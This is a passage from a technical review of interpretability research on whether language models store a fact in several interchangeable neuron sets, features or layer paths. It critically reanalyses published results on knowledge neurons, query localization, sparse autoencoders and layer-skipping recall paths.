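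### Results on GPT-2 and LLaMA2

The comparison included the older pair search and three standard clustering methods that used the same distances. Of these, hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the nearest clusters, performed best on average. A dash means the method produced no result with that number of groups.

| Groups | GPT-2, new method | GPT-2, hierarchical | LLaMA2, new method | LLaMA2, hierarchical |
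|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 45.10 | 1.37 | 12.80 | 15.66 |
| 3 | 58.58 | 7.36 | 17.31 | 5.33 |
| 4 | 14.57 | 10.78 | 12.18 | – |
| 5 | 10.06 | 13.78 | 12.49 | – |
| 6 | 19.28 | 10.25 | 7.36 | – |
| 7 | 13.31 | – | 6.41 | – |
| 8 | – | – | 12.85 | – |
| Average | 26.82 | 8.71 | 11.63 | 10.50 |
| Average without the first row | 23.16 | 10.54 | 11.43 | 5.33 |

Every row except the last comes from Chen and colleagues. On GPT-2, the new method's average score is about three times its rival's, but only about twice if we leave out the two-group scores, which are in a different unit. Much of the remaining lead comes from the three-group row. Without that row as well, the averages are 14.3 for the new method and 11.6 for its rival.

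On LLaMA2 the correction helps the new method. Hierarchical clustering produced results for only two sizes there. It won at two groups with 15.66 and scored a doubtful 5.33 at three, so its average of 10.50 comes largely from the two-group score. K-means, another standard method, also beat the new method at two groups, with 13.30. But the new method is well ahead of K-means and DBSCAN, the third standard method, at every size from three to eight, so its lead on LLaMA2 doesn't depend on how the scores are averaged.

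It's less clear that the new method's lead comes from better clustering. The method discards groups that can't produce the answer, and the paper describes no such filter for the standard methods. Applying the same probability filter to all of them would have separated the effect of clustering from the effect of filtering. A comparison with random groups would have been even more useful, because if the neurons' contributions simply add up, almost any grouping might score well.

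The raw changes in probability are easier to interpret than the ratio. For two groups, the preprint gives these averages:

| Model | One group off | Both off |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | −7.9% | −53% |
| LLaMA2-7b | −2.8% | −15.6% |

In GPT-2, a probability of 0.90 would fall to 0.83 without one group and 0.42 without both. In LLaMA2, it would fall to 0.87 without one and 0.76 without both. The LLaMA2 result doesn't fit the definition, under which the answer should largely disappear when all the groups are off. The model probably still gives the same answer in most cases, so much of what produces it must lie outside the two groups.

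The GPT-2 result is better evidence. Two groups that simply add to the logit margin can also produce a small fall when one is off and a large fall when both are, but only if the model starts out giving the answer a probability close to 1. Suppose there are two possible answers and two equal, additive groups, each of which lowers the probability by 7.9 per cent when off alone. From a starting probability of 0.90, switching off both would lower it by about 20 per cent. For a fall of 53 per cent, the starting probability would have to be about 0.992. Chen and colleagues don't report the starting probabilities, but it would be surprising if a model as small as GPT-2 assigned such a high probability to the name of a given team's coach in 2013. The groups may therefore compensate for each other to some degree. Large rises and falls for individual facts could also cancel out in the 7.9 per cent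 average, but checking this would require the results for each fact.

There is some doubt about the reported numbers. Chen and colleagues excluded facts for which the change in probability exceeded 900, because they judged that the model hadn't known them. If this means 900 per cent, the change can't be a fall, since a probability can't fall by more than 100 per cent. Either the rule removes cases in which suppression made the right answer over ten times as likely, or the calculation differs from the printed formula. The second explanation seems more likely, because the preprint reports an average fall of 125.5 per cent for the new method on LLaMA2 with twelve groups, which the formula can't produce.

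### Significance tests and French

Chen and colleagues used t-tests to compare the new method's scores with each rival's, and every p-value was below 0.00001. These p-values are weaker evidence than they look, because a standard t-test assumes independent observations. The tests used 34,963 "facts", but TempLAMA has only 4,050 distinct ones and asks about most of them for several years. Its yearly question counts add up to 34,908, so nearly all of the 34,963 must be the same facts repeated with different dates. These repeats are not independent, since where Tom Brady played in 2014, for example, helps predict where he played in 2015.

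Effect sizes don't grow with the number of observations in the same way. Cohen's $d$ divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. Comparing the new method with hierarchical clustering gave a $d$ of 1.12 on GPT-2 but only 0.13 on LLaMA2. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, a randomly chosen score from the new method would beat one from hierarchical clustering about 79 per cent of the time on GPT-2 and 54 per cent on LLaMA2. The paper describes its effects as moderate to large, but 0.13 is small by the usual conventions.

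Chen and colleagues tested whether the method works in another language by applying it to French questions from mLAMA on LLaMA2-7b. It averaged 11.38, compared with 5.30 for K-means, the only other method they tested. Without the first column, the averages are 10.2 and 4.7. They describe the columns as layers in the appendix, but the headings run from 2 to 8, like the group counts in the main table. They conclude that the method captures basic structures in the network rather than features of one language. The method does get similar scores in French, but to show that it finds the same neurons, they would have had to ask for the same facts in both languages and compare the groups.

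None of these tests shows whether the groups have different functions in other contexts, as degeneracy requires. The paper's experiments on fine-tuning and garbled questions don't show this either, because they treat all of a fact's groups as one set.

Any errors in the list of knowledge neurons also affect the clustering. If AMIG selects many routing neurons like those in *Darkness Visible*, the clusters may partly reflect how the model routes information.

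Independent researchers would need the code to check much of this. According to the published paper, the code will be released soon, but the description in heng840's repository covers only the pair search.

### Other ways to search

Later work has not repeated the clustering, but it suggests that several groups will often pass a test of sufficiency. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that in tiny networks trained on logical functions, where researchers can check every possible circuit, several circuits often reproduce the network's behaviour without error, and that the number of such circuits grows with the size of the network.

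*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a condition under which two circuits with little overlap can both preserve a model's accuracy. The proof assumes that contributions to the residual stream add up and that the rest of the model responds to them roughly linearly. If the two circuits' contributions to every answer's score differ by at most $\delta$, and the right answer leads by more than $2\delta$, either circuit gives the right answer. The lead must exceed $2\delta$ because the right answer may lose $\delta$ while another answer gains $\delta$. With a lead of 3, for example, the contributions may differ by anything below 1.5. The theorem doesn't show that such circuits exist in any particular model, but it suggests comparing what two groups add to each answer's score, which is a more informative test than a probability of 0.3.

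*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) comes closest to a direct check. It takes small groups of neurons located in pretrained models from three families and tests every subset to determine how much of each group is necessary and whether separate parts can each perform the group's function. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. If alternatives came mainly from spare margin, one might expect the reverse, though this depends on what counts as performing the function.

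The same study found that setting activations to zero and replacing them with activations from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. The GCR results all depend on zeroing, so some of the apparent compensation between groups could be an artefact of that method.

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, don't start from knowledge neurons at all. They train a mask that selects attention heads and neurons from the whole model, by minimising a sum of four penalties:

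$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}$$

The first term is low if switching off the selected parts stops the model from giving the answer. The second is low if pasting their activations into a question with the subject blanked out restores the answer. The third penalises effects on other facts and on the same fact in other question formats, and the fourth, with weight $\beta$, keeps the selection small. The researchers then test each mask on phrasings it wasn't trained on.

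In four models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters, they found separate sets of parts for the same fact in different formats, such as open and multiple-choice questions. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the set for one format lowered accuracy on that format by 29 to 89 per cent, while accuracy on other facts and formats changed by at most 8 per cent. Pasting in the set's activations recovered 69 to 102 per cent of the accuracy lost by blanking out the subject. These tests are stricter than those for the clustered groups, particularly because they include other facts.

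But the sets are not backups for one another. If the set for open questions is turned off, the model fails on open questions even though the set for multiple-choice questions is intact. Elhelo and colleagues make this distinction and leave open how many interchangeable sets a fact has within one format. They suggest running the search again with the first set excluded, to look for another that is both necessary and sufficient. That wouldn't quite work for backups, because if two sets can replace each other, neither is necessary. Finding backups would instead require dropping the first penalty, looking for several sets that are each sufficient, and checking that the model loses the answer when all of them are off.

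## Whether the neuron sets change with the wording of the question

Rewording a question might have an effect similar to the format change that Elhelo and colleagues studied. A model could use one set of neurons to complete "The capital of Tanzania is" and another to complete "Tanzania's capital is". A researcher who pooled the neurons from both phrasings would find two sets for one fact, even though neither set could replace the other.

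In *Knowledge Localization* (2025), Chen, Cao and colleagues, from the group that proposed degenerate knowledge neurons, looked at whether a fact's neurons change with the wording of the question. Much of the field assumes that each fact has its own small set of neurons, however the question is worded. They call this assumption knowledge localization and question it. They propose an alternative, query localization, in which many facts have different neurons for different questions, and attention determines which neurons respond.

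### One fact in three phrasings

Chen and colleagues locate knowledge neurons separately for each of $k$ phrasings, which gives the sets $N_1$ to $N_k$. The consistency score is the share of these neurons that appear in more than one set:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\left|\{n : n \text{ is in more than one } N_i\}\right|}{\left|N_1 \cup \dots \cup N_k\right|}$$

A stricter version counts only neurons that appear in every set. Chen and colleagues prefer the looser one because a single localisation error can't remove a neuron that recurs elsewhere. Here is an invented example:

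| Phrasing | Neurons found |
|---|---|
| The capital of Tanzania is | a, b, c, d |
| Tanzania's capital is | a, b, e, f |
| The capital city of Tanzania is | a, g, h, i |

Two of the nine neurons, a and b, appear more than once, so the score is 2/9, or 0.22. The stricter score is 1/9, or 0.11. Chen and colleagues call a fact consistent if it scores above their main cut-off of 0.1. This fact would count as consistent, even though seven of its nine neurons appear for only one phrasing.

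A high score doesn't prove that the neurons store the fact. The routing neurons in *Darkness Visible* scored highly on almost every prompt, and neurons like these would raise the consistency of any fact. The neuron sets for different phrasings of one fact would also need to overlap much more than the sets for different facts.

A low score is ambiguous too. Suppose 40 neurons contribute about equally to a fact, and small differences in wording put a random four of them above the attribution cut-off each time. With three phrasings, the score would be about 0.10, which could be mistaken for evidence of three nearly separate sets. With nine phrasings, it would be about 0.37, because each neuron has more chances to recur. The score therefore depends partly on how many phrasings the researchers used.

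Suppression can help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Phrasing 1, its own set off | Phrasing 1, all sets off | Phrasing 2, only phrasing 1's set off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stable store | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A separate store for each phrasing | Fails | Fails | Answers |
| Sets that back each other up | Answers | Fails | Answers |
| Noise in the attribution | Answers | Usually answers | Answers |

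Only the third row describes interchangeable stores. With noise, switching off all the sets might still make the model fail if they contain enough neurons to damage it generally.

### How consistent the sets are

Chen and colleagues applied the score to 27,610 facts from ParaRel, a collection of fill-in-the-blank questions with an average of eight or nine phrasings per relation. They tried three localisation methods: Dai and colleagues' method, their own AMIG, and a variant that changes the input one word at a time. The average scores below come from Dai and colleagues' method.

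| Model | Inconsistent facts, method of Dai and colleagues | Inconsistent by all three methods | Average score, consistent facts | Average score, inconsistent facts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 42% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| LLaMA2-7b | 60% | 55% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA3-8b | 84% | 77% | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Even for the consistent facts, about four in five neurons appear for only one phrasing, which is perhaps more striking than the share of facts that are inconsistent. The division between consistent and inconsistent facts depends partly on the cut-off score. When Chen and colleagues used a statistical procedure to choose the cut-off for each model, the share of inconsistent facts was 79 per cent in LLaMA2 and 77 per cent in LLaMA3, so the apparent rise between those two models disappeared. They also report a highly significant difference in score between the two groups, but using the score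 to form the groups guaranteed this difference.

Random selection from a modest pool of neurons can't easily explain the lowest scores. With nine phrasings, the pool would have to be more than a hundred times as large as each set to produce a score of 0.03. The three methods also agree, which suggests that the result isn't a quirk of one of them. But all three use integrated gradients, so they could share an error.

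In one pair of examples from GPT-2, changing "has the position of" to "holds the position of" left the neurons for Suleiman I, a shah, largely the same but gave a different set for Christoph Ahlhaus, a German mayor. Chen and colleagues speculate that models have consistent neurons for facts they learned well in training, but did not test this.

*Query Circuits* (2025) offers preliminary evidence that a model uses some of the same connections to answer different wordings of a question. It compares circuits, meaning sets of connections that reproduce an answer, for several paraphrases of one name-completion question. The circuits shared a set of connections, but another 23 appeared in every circuit except the one for the original wording. A search that uses a single phrasing can therefore miss connections that can be found with other phrasings.

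### Erasing the neurons for one phrasing

Chen and colleagues next erased neurons by setting their weights to zero and checked whether the models still answered. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. These are the results for inconsistent facts:

| Model | Neurons erased | Fails on the original phrasing | Fails on other phrasings | Rise in perplexity |
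|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | For the original phrasing | 50% | 9% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | For all phrasings | 65% | 60% | 202% |
| GPT-2 | Steady across phrasings | 55% | 40% | 10% |
| LLaMA2-7b | For the original phrasing | 36% | 11% | 3% |
| LLaMA2-7b | For all phrasings | 44% | 45% | 150% |
| LLaMA2-7b | Steady across phrasings | 35% | 35% | 6% |
| LLaMA3-8b | For the original phrasing | 34% | 4% | 5% |
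| LLaMA3-8b | For all phrasings | 36% | 40% | 105% |
| LLaMA3-8b | Steady across phrasings | 34% | 30% | 9% |

Erasing the neurons for one phrasing of a question stopped LLaMA3 from answering that phrasing in 34 per cent of cases, but stopped it from answering other phrasings in only 4 per cent. Where the erasure worked, the result is consistent with each phrasing relying on separate neurons.

In the other two-thirds of cases, LLaMA3 still answered the question after the neurons for that phrasing were erased. If the sets for other phrasings had served as backups, erasing them too should have made it fail. Doing so raised the failure rate by only two percentage points, even though perplexity doubled. In GPT-2 the failure rate rose more, from 50 to 65 per cent, but perplexity tripled, so some of the extra failures may reflect general damage. Erasing the same number of random neurons would have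 shown how many. These results give little support to the idea that the sets for different phrasings are interchangeable stores, because whatever preserved the answer in LLaMA3 was mostly outside all of them.

The last row for each model comes from a method that selects neurons with steady scores. It computes 0.7 times a neuron's average attribution score over the phrasings minus 0.3 times the standard deviation. With seven or more phrasings, a neuron that scores in only one of them gets a negative total, however high that score is, so the selected neurons must contribute to several phrasings.

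Chen and colleagues present the method as an application of query localization, but its success raises a problem for their account. If the phrasings of an inconsistent fact had no neurons in common, the method would find nothing. Yet erasing the steady neurons stopped LLaMA3 from answering 30 per cent of the other phrasings, the same share as when Chen and colleagues erased the neurons for a single phrasing of a consistent fact. The figures were also fairly close in GPT-2 (40 against 47 per cent) and LLaMA2 (35 against 34). Many inconsistent facts do seem to have shared neurons that the original cut-off missed. A neuron that scores just below the cut-off for every phrasing would not appear in any set.

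### The part attention plays

Query localization also needs something to select the right neurons for each question. Chen and colleagues looked for it in the attention layers, where each head assigns weights to the positions in the text. They added up the weight each position received and called the positions above a cut-off knowledge synapses. Suppressing the attention to these positions lowered the activation of that question's knowledge neurons and the probability of the answer. The activation of neurons for other phrasings, and of randomly chosen neurons, changed little.

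This fits the idea that attention selects neurons, but it could also happen without a selection mechanism specific to facts. Neurons that respond strongly to a question should respond less whenever less information from the question reaches them through attention. The cut-off appears to be only 0.3 times the average weight, so the intervention may also have been quite broad.

Chen and colleagues found that boosting this attention affected the answer less than suppressing it did, and concluded that attention selects knowledge rather than storing it. But when a model already gives an answer a high probability, that probability can't rise much, whatever role attention plays.

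If attention does select one set of neurons for each wording, the other sets could still hold the fact but would not normally help with that question. They could serve as backups only if the model began to use them after losing the selected set. The small effect of erasing all the sets in LLaMA3 is evidence against this.

### The same method applied to grammar

A deeper objection is that knowledge neurons may not hold knowledge at all. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses", to look for neurons that help BERT choose between "this", "that", "these" and "those".

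The search found two neurons in the upper layers. One passed the filters in 93 per cent of the word pairs with "this" and 75 per cent of those with "that". The other passed in every pair with "these" or "those". Suppressing the second neuron made plural words less likely, including words not used in the search, such as "both" and "several". By Dai and colleagues' measures, these neurons were about as localised as those for facts, and they were in the same layers.

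But the plural neuron's effects don't match the rules of grammar exactly. Suppressing it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often appears with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of which words tend to appear together, which they call token expression patterns. They argue that the same is true of facts.

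They also point out that suppression seldom changes the model's choice. In the test with the largest effect, BERT went from choosing the right word every time to choosing it 94.8 per cent of the time. In an earlier evaluation that they cite, editing knowledge neurons successfully changed facts in 1.66 to 47.86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

Niu and colleagues then tested ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one feed-forward layer. After they changed the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it named a lawyer as the person to see for a toothache, but still named a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues argue that if the edits had changed knowledge, they would have carried over to these related prompts.

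The method also finds neurons for grammar, so it isn't specific to facts. This is unsurprising, since it scores whatever raises the probability of a chosen word, and both facts and grammatical rules can do that. The neurons it finds for Tanzania may still hold information about Tanzania.

The weak effects are a better argument, because a set of neurons that barely changes the answer is unlikely to store the fact. But they aren't conclusive either. BERT's logit margin may have been large enough for it to choose correctly without the plural neuron, or other neurons may have compensated for its absence.

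The failed edits are the most ambiguous. A model with separate mechanisms for each direction of a fact, or for "toothache" and "tooth pain", would behave inconsistently if only one of them were edited. Niu and colleagues see such inconsistency as evidence against knowledge, but it could also mean that the knowledge is stored in several places.

*Darkness Visible* supports their view with a different test. For 160 factual prompts, it adds up the contributions of neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small, leaving out the routing neurons. The right answer reached the top ten in only 18 cases, mostly phrases with few possible endings, such as "300,000 km per". For the prompt about France, Paris ranked 6,092nd. This suggests that the layer adjusts earlier layers' predictions, but it is little evidence of where those layers store facts.

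### Neurons that do predict answers

Other experiments answer part of this objection by showing that one can choose neurons and predict which answers will suffer. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, turned questions into multiple-choice form, varied the template and shuffled the options. They added up each neuron's attribution scores over these versions, then multiplied the total by

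$$\log \frac{|C|}{c_n + 1}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of questions and $c_n$ is the number for which neuron $n$ scored highly. With 552 questions, a neuron that scores highly for only four of them gets nearly 50 times the weight of one that scores highly for 500. They also removed neurons that promote common words or option letters.

In Llama-2-7B, suppressing the remaining neurons changed answers to the chosen school-subject questions 5.6 times as much as answers in other fields. For questions in six languages, the ratio was 36. An adapted version of Dai and colleagues' method had ratios of 1.0 and 1.8. Much of that method's poor selectivity therefore seems to come from neurons that respond to the form of the question, and pooling several wordings helps remove them. But the comparison questions came from other fields, so the selected neurons might be specific to biology or French rather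 than to one fact.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found more stable neurons by looking for the subject of a question instead of the fact. They gave Qwen2.5-7B many prompts about one person or place and ranked neurons by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean activation})^2}{\text{standard deviation of activation}}$$

after putting every neuron's activations on a common scale. The score is high for neurons that respond strongly and equally to every prompt. For 99 per cent of 200 popular subjects, the top neuron was in one of the first six layers. The top neuron for Barack Obama stayed the same under most misspellings and variants of his name, and they report similar stability for acronyms and for other languages.

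Yona and colleagues tested these neurons by multiplying their activations by a negative number. With a factor of −3, recall about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, on a scale where 0 is the model's recall for an unknown name, while recall about Donald Trump hardly changed. By their criteria, 131 of the 200 neurons had this kind of selective effect. But a negative factor reverses a neuron's output rather than just suppressing it, so the result shows that the neuron can block recall but not that recall depends on it.

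Yona and colleagues' other test is closer to a test of sufficiency. They replaced the subject's name with "X", gave that position an average of the vectors for many subjects, and activated one neuron. The right answer was then among the model's top five for 63.3 per cent of the questions it could answer when it saw the name, compared with 1.8 per cent with the average vector alone or with another subject's neuron. They tuned the strength of the activation for each subject, which they acknowledge can make the result look better. The causal evidence was weaker in the other six models they tried.

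These neurons are consistent with the findings on wording. The ParaRel phrasings keep the subject's name and reword the relation, so a model could recognise Tanzania with the same early neuron each time but use different later neurons depending on how the question asks for the capital. Those later neurons would all depend on the early one, so suppressing it should impair the model's answers to every phrasing.

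### Whether the neuron is the right unit

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to divide up a model's activity. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a vector $h$ of the model's activations as a sum of directions, only a few of which are in use at any time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j(h)\, d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$ is called a feature, $f_j(h)$ is how strongly it is present, and $b$ is a constant. A feature can spread over many neurons, and each neuron can contribute to many features. If one feature for a fact covers 20 neurons, and each wording pushes different ones above the attribution cut-off, a researcher looking at neurons will find several sets for a single feature.

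*The Knowledge Microscope*, by the same group as *Knowledge Localization*, compares features with knowledge neurons on ParaRel facts in Google's Gemma-2 models. Removing the strongest features from the residual stream after a feed-forward layer lowered the right answer's probability by about 85 per cent, roughly 1.9 times the effect of removing the knowledge neurons. Removing one such feature lowered it by about 60 per cent, three times the effect of removing one neuron. A fact typically activated fewer features than neurons, and could activate 20 or more neurons.

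The comparison somewhat favours features, because the residual stream also carries what attention and earlier layers have added. Features taken from the feed-forward activations alone can be more fairly compared with neurons, and their effect was only slightly smaller. But removing a feature also replaces the original activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which can reduce the probability by itself.

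The result that bears most directly on wording comes from an erasure experiment. The researchers taught Gemma-2 1,500 invented private facts, each in six phrasings, and then tried to erase them by setting weights to zero:

| Measure | Neurons | Features |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fails on the original phrasing | 65% | 80% |
| Fails on other phrasings | 25% | 70% |
| Still answers unrelated questions | 20% | 70% |

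All the figures are approximate. The gap between the original and other phrasings shrinks from 40 percentage points to 10, as expected if the features are less tied to wording. But the neuron method did unusually badly here. In *Knowledge Localization*, the models still answered at least 79 per cent of unrelated questions after one phrasing's neurons were erased, though the models and facts were different. The experiment also measured answers, not the overlap between sets, so the smaller gap could reflect less apparent multiplicity or just a better choice of weights to remove.

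*The Knowledge Microscope* found that features split into finer ones as the autoencoder grew, so the number of features per fact depends partly on the autoencoder size the researcher chose. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that autoencoders trained separately on the same activations can also learn different features. With a suitable design, the researchers reached a consistency of 0.80 between runs, where 1 would be a perfect match.

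It's also uncertain how well features separate one fact from another. *SAEBench* (2025) includes a test that transfers selected features from Tokyo to Paris. Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, casts doubt on whether sparse-autoencoder features help isolate variables that researchers already know a model uses. Yona and colleagues found single neurons for well-known people, which also suggests that the neuron is sometimes an adequate unit.

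*Knowledge Localization* defends the use of neurons, arguing that they are the most natural unit and the easiest to verify because they exist in the model without further training. To test directly whether features reduce the number of apparent stores, one could compute the consistency score for features and neurons on the same phrasings, repeat this with several autoencoders, and then suppress the resulting sets separately and together.

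## Alternative routes through the layers for the same fact

A fact that looks scattered across neurons and features might still depend on a few whole layers. Hochman and colleagues looked for sets of layers that are enough for a model to recall a fact about a subject. They call such a set an attribute-computation path, and they found at least two for most facts. If each of two paths could supply the fact without the other, the model would store the fact in two sets of layers.

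### Finding one route

For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", Hochman and colleagues intervene only at the tokens of "Angela Merkel", because earlier work suggests that a model gathers facts about a subject at the tokens of the subject's name. The other tokens pass through every layer as usual.

Their first operation, lock, copies the name's representation after layer $\ell$ into every later layer, which stops any further processing of the name. The earliest layer at which the answer survives this is

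$$\ell_{\text{attr}} = \min\{\ell : M(P \mid \mathrm{lock}(\ell)) = M(P)\}$$

where $M(P)$ is the word that the model ranks first for prompt $P$. If they lock Merkel's representation too early, the model continues with a word such as "The". Layer 9 is the first at which it answers "German".

The model may not need all the layers up to that point. To find out which ones it can skip, Hochman and colleagues use a second operation, isolate, and a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", for which the model answers "English". The two names have the same number of tokens, so activations from one prompt fit into the other. For a path of layers $\alpha_1 < \dots < \alpha_k$, the input to layer $\ell$ at the name's position becomes

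$$I_\ell \leftarrow \begin{cases} E & \text{if } \ell = \alpha_1 \\ O_{\alpha_{i-1}} & \text{if } \ell = \alpha_i \text{ and } i > 1 \\ \hat{I}_\ell & \text{if } \ell < \alpha_k \text{ is not on the path} \end{cases}$$

Here $E$ is Merkel's embedding (the representation before any layer has processed it), $O_{\alpha_{i-1}}$ is the output of the previous layer on the path, and $\hat{I}_\ell$ is the input to layer $\ell$ in the run about Gates. Merkel's representation passes only through the layers on the path. At skipped layers, later words receive information from Gates's representation instead.

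The search is greedy, which means that it takes the longest jump that works at each step and never reconsiders it. In the Merkel example, it goes as follows:

1. Send Merkel's embedding straight to layer 5. The model answers "English", so this jump is too long.
2. Send the embedding to layer 4 instead. The model answers "German", so layer 4 joins the path.
3. Send the output of layer 4 as far as possible. The longest jump that works is to layer 8, which joins the path too.
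4. Lock the output of layer 8. If the model answers "German", the path is complete. If not, the search continues to layer 9.

In each attempt, the layers after the landing point run normally, and the model must still produce the answer both with and without a lock at layer 9.

Hochman and colleagues call the resulting path minimal, meaning that no layer can be dropped from it. The greedy search makes this likely but doesn't guarantee it. A jump that fails when all the later layers run might succeed when the model skips some of them, and the search doesn't retest failed jumps.

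### Lifting the depth limit

To find an alternative path, Hochman and colleagues remove the limit at $\ell_{\text{attr}}$ and let the same search jump to any layer in the model. For Merkel, the first jump could now land beyond layer 9. The search still stops as soon as locking the last layer on the path gives the right answer.

They ran both searches on LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. The prompts came from CounterFact, a collection of questions about subjects and their attributes. For each model, they chose 2,000 prompts that it answered correctly with a single token. The second search found a different path from the first search in 80.1 per cent of cases for LLaMA and 82.7 per cent for Qwen3.

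| Average | LLaMA, primary | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen3, primary | Qwen3, alternative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Last layer needed | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Path length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

LLaMA's primary paths are a poor fit for the paper's title, which describes recall as non-contiguous. Only 33.1 per cent of them skip a layer, compared with 78.6 per cent in Qwen3. An average primary path in LLaMA uses about 4.9 of the 5.6 layers up to its end, counting layer 0, so LLaMA usually just needs its first few layers. Its alternative paths are much sparser and use about 8.5 of the first 14.9 layers.

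The alternative paths are deeper partly because the search always picks the deepest layer that works. Giving it a deeper range therefore tends to produce a deeper path even if shallower alternatives exist. The paths' extra length is more informative because the procedure doesn't favour long paths, and it suggests that the deeper layers do the job less efficiently.

Some questions seemed to need more layers than others. For example, asking for a continent sometimes took fewer layers than asking for the location of a company's headquarters. But the ranking of relations by number of layers differed between the two models, and between primary and alternative paths. Hochman and colleagues infer that alternative paths process facts differently, though a greedy search could also change the ranking by missing shorter paths.

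They also joined the beginning of a primary path to the end of an alternative one. At least one such hybrid worked for 35.4 per cent of prompts in LLaMA and 32.8 per cent in Qwen3, with averages of 2.75 and 4.13 successful combinations per prompt. This shows that a later layer can often use the output of an earlier layer that doesn't normally feed it directly. The hybrids don't add to the number of stores, since every layer in them comes from one of the two original paths.

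### What the end of a route contains

If a path is a self-contained store, the representation at its end should be enough to produce the answer. Hochman and colleagues tested this with four interventions at the name's position:

- **Knockout** runs the path to its end, then replaces the representation in all later layers with the one for Gates.
- **Downstream injection** puts the path's final representation into all later layers and Gates into all earlier ones.
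- **Path plus continuation** puts the final representation into the path's own layers and all later ones, and leaves Gates only in the skipped layers.
- **Global broadcast** puts the final representation into every layer.

The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the model failed to give the right answer.

| Path | Knockout | Downstream injection | Path plus continuation | Global broadcast |
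|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA, primary | 99.50 | 44.50 | 34.45 | 37.00 |
| LLaMA, alternative | 94.95 | 76.60 | 48.25 | 61.95 |
| Qwen3, primary | 99.40 | 56.05 | 53.20 | 62.65 |
| Qwen3, alternative | 94.35 | 76.85 | 64.55 | 78.65 |

The knockout failures show that later words still need to read Merkel's representation after the path ends. They provide little evidence about backups, because the intervention also overwrites any deeper layers that could have served as backups.

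Downstream injection is closer to a test of sufficiency. The final representation alone gave the right answer for 55.5 per cent of LLaMA's primary paths but only 23.4 per cent of its alternative paths. In the other cases, the model apparently also needed information from earlier along the path. Hochman and colleagues conclude that a path often works as a unit and can't be treated as a pipeline whose final output contains everything the model needs.

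These failure rates probably exaggerate how often information was missing. In downstream injection, the early layers contain information about Gates, which may push the model towards "English". Global broadcast removes Gates entirely, yet it still failed for 37 per cent of LLaMA's primary paths, and in Qwen3 it failed more often than path plus continuation did. Those extra failures can't come from competing information about Gates, and more likely occurred because early layers were given a kind of representation they normally never receive.

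A layer on the path can transform Merkel's representation for the next layer, and it can also pass information about her to later words through attention. Hochman and colleagues separated these roles in a further test. They gave the layer Gates's representation as input but restored its correct output for Merkel. If the answer stayed the same, the layer was needed only to transform the representation. At least one layer had to pass information to later words in 50.1 per cent of LLaMA's primary paths and 80.6 per cent of its alternative paths. The figures for Qwen3 were 63.8 and 82.4 per cent.

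About 15 per cent of paths needed this as early as layer 0, before the model had processed the name. At later words in those prompts, the model was using something close to the bare name, and it may have done part of the recall there, outside the path.

A path might also reach the right answer without identifying the person. "Merkel" is a German surname, so a model could guess "German" from the name alone. Hochman and colleagues separately tested whether the model could write out the subject's full name when representations from along the paths were copied into another prompt. It succeeded for only 12.9 per cent of LLaMA's primary paths and 9.1 per cent of its alternative paths. The test may miss names that are present in another form, but with rates this low, such shortcuts remain possible. Repeating the search on native German speakers with names from other languages would help rule them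 out.

### Two routes and the neurons they share

A jump that sends the output of layer 4 straight to layer 8 has the same effect on Merkel's representation as removing everything that layers 5, 6 and 7 add to the residual stream at her name. An alternative path therefore shows that the model can recall the fact without the skipped layers processing the name. It would be evidence of a second store if the skipped layers contained the whole of the first store.

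Hochman and colleagues count two paths as distinct if they differ in any way, so a path through layers 2, 4 and 8 is distinct from one through layers 2, 4 and 12. The averages don't show how much the paths overlap. In LLaMA, the average primary and alternative paths end about 9.3 layers apart, and the alternative uses 8.5 layers in total, so the two could share several layers or almost none. Maps of layer use show that the alternatives rely more on deeper layers, but these maps combine all the prompts and don't show the overlap for any one fact.

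If two paths share a layer, the same neurons could supply the fact on both. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues found that the strongest neuron for nearly every popular subject in Qwen2.5-7B was in one of the first six layers. If both paths for Merkel include the layer with the strongest neuron for Merkel, suppressing that neuron might block both.

Even paths with no layer in common can use the same neurons, because the experiment restricts only what happens at the name. At the word "is", all 32 layers of LLaMA run no matter which path the researchers are testing. Suppose a neuron in layer 20 promotes "German" at that position whenever attention brings in information about Germany. Both paths could supply that information, but they would depend on the same neuron to link Germany to its language. Researchers could detect this by running each path separately, finding the neurons at "is" that contribute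 most to "German" in each run, and suppressing the ones that the two runs share.

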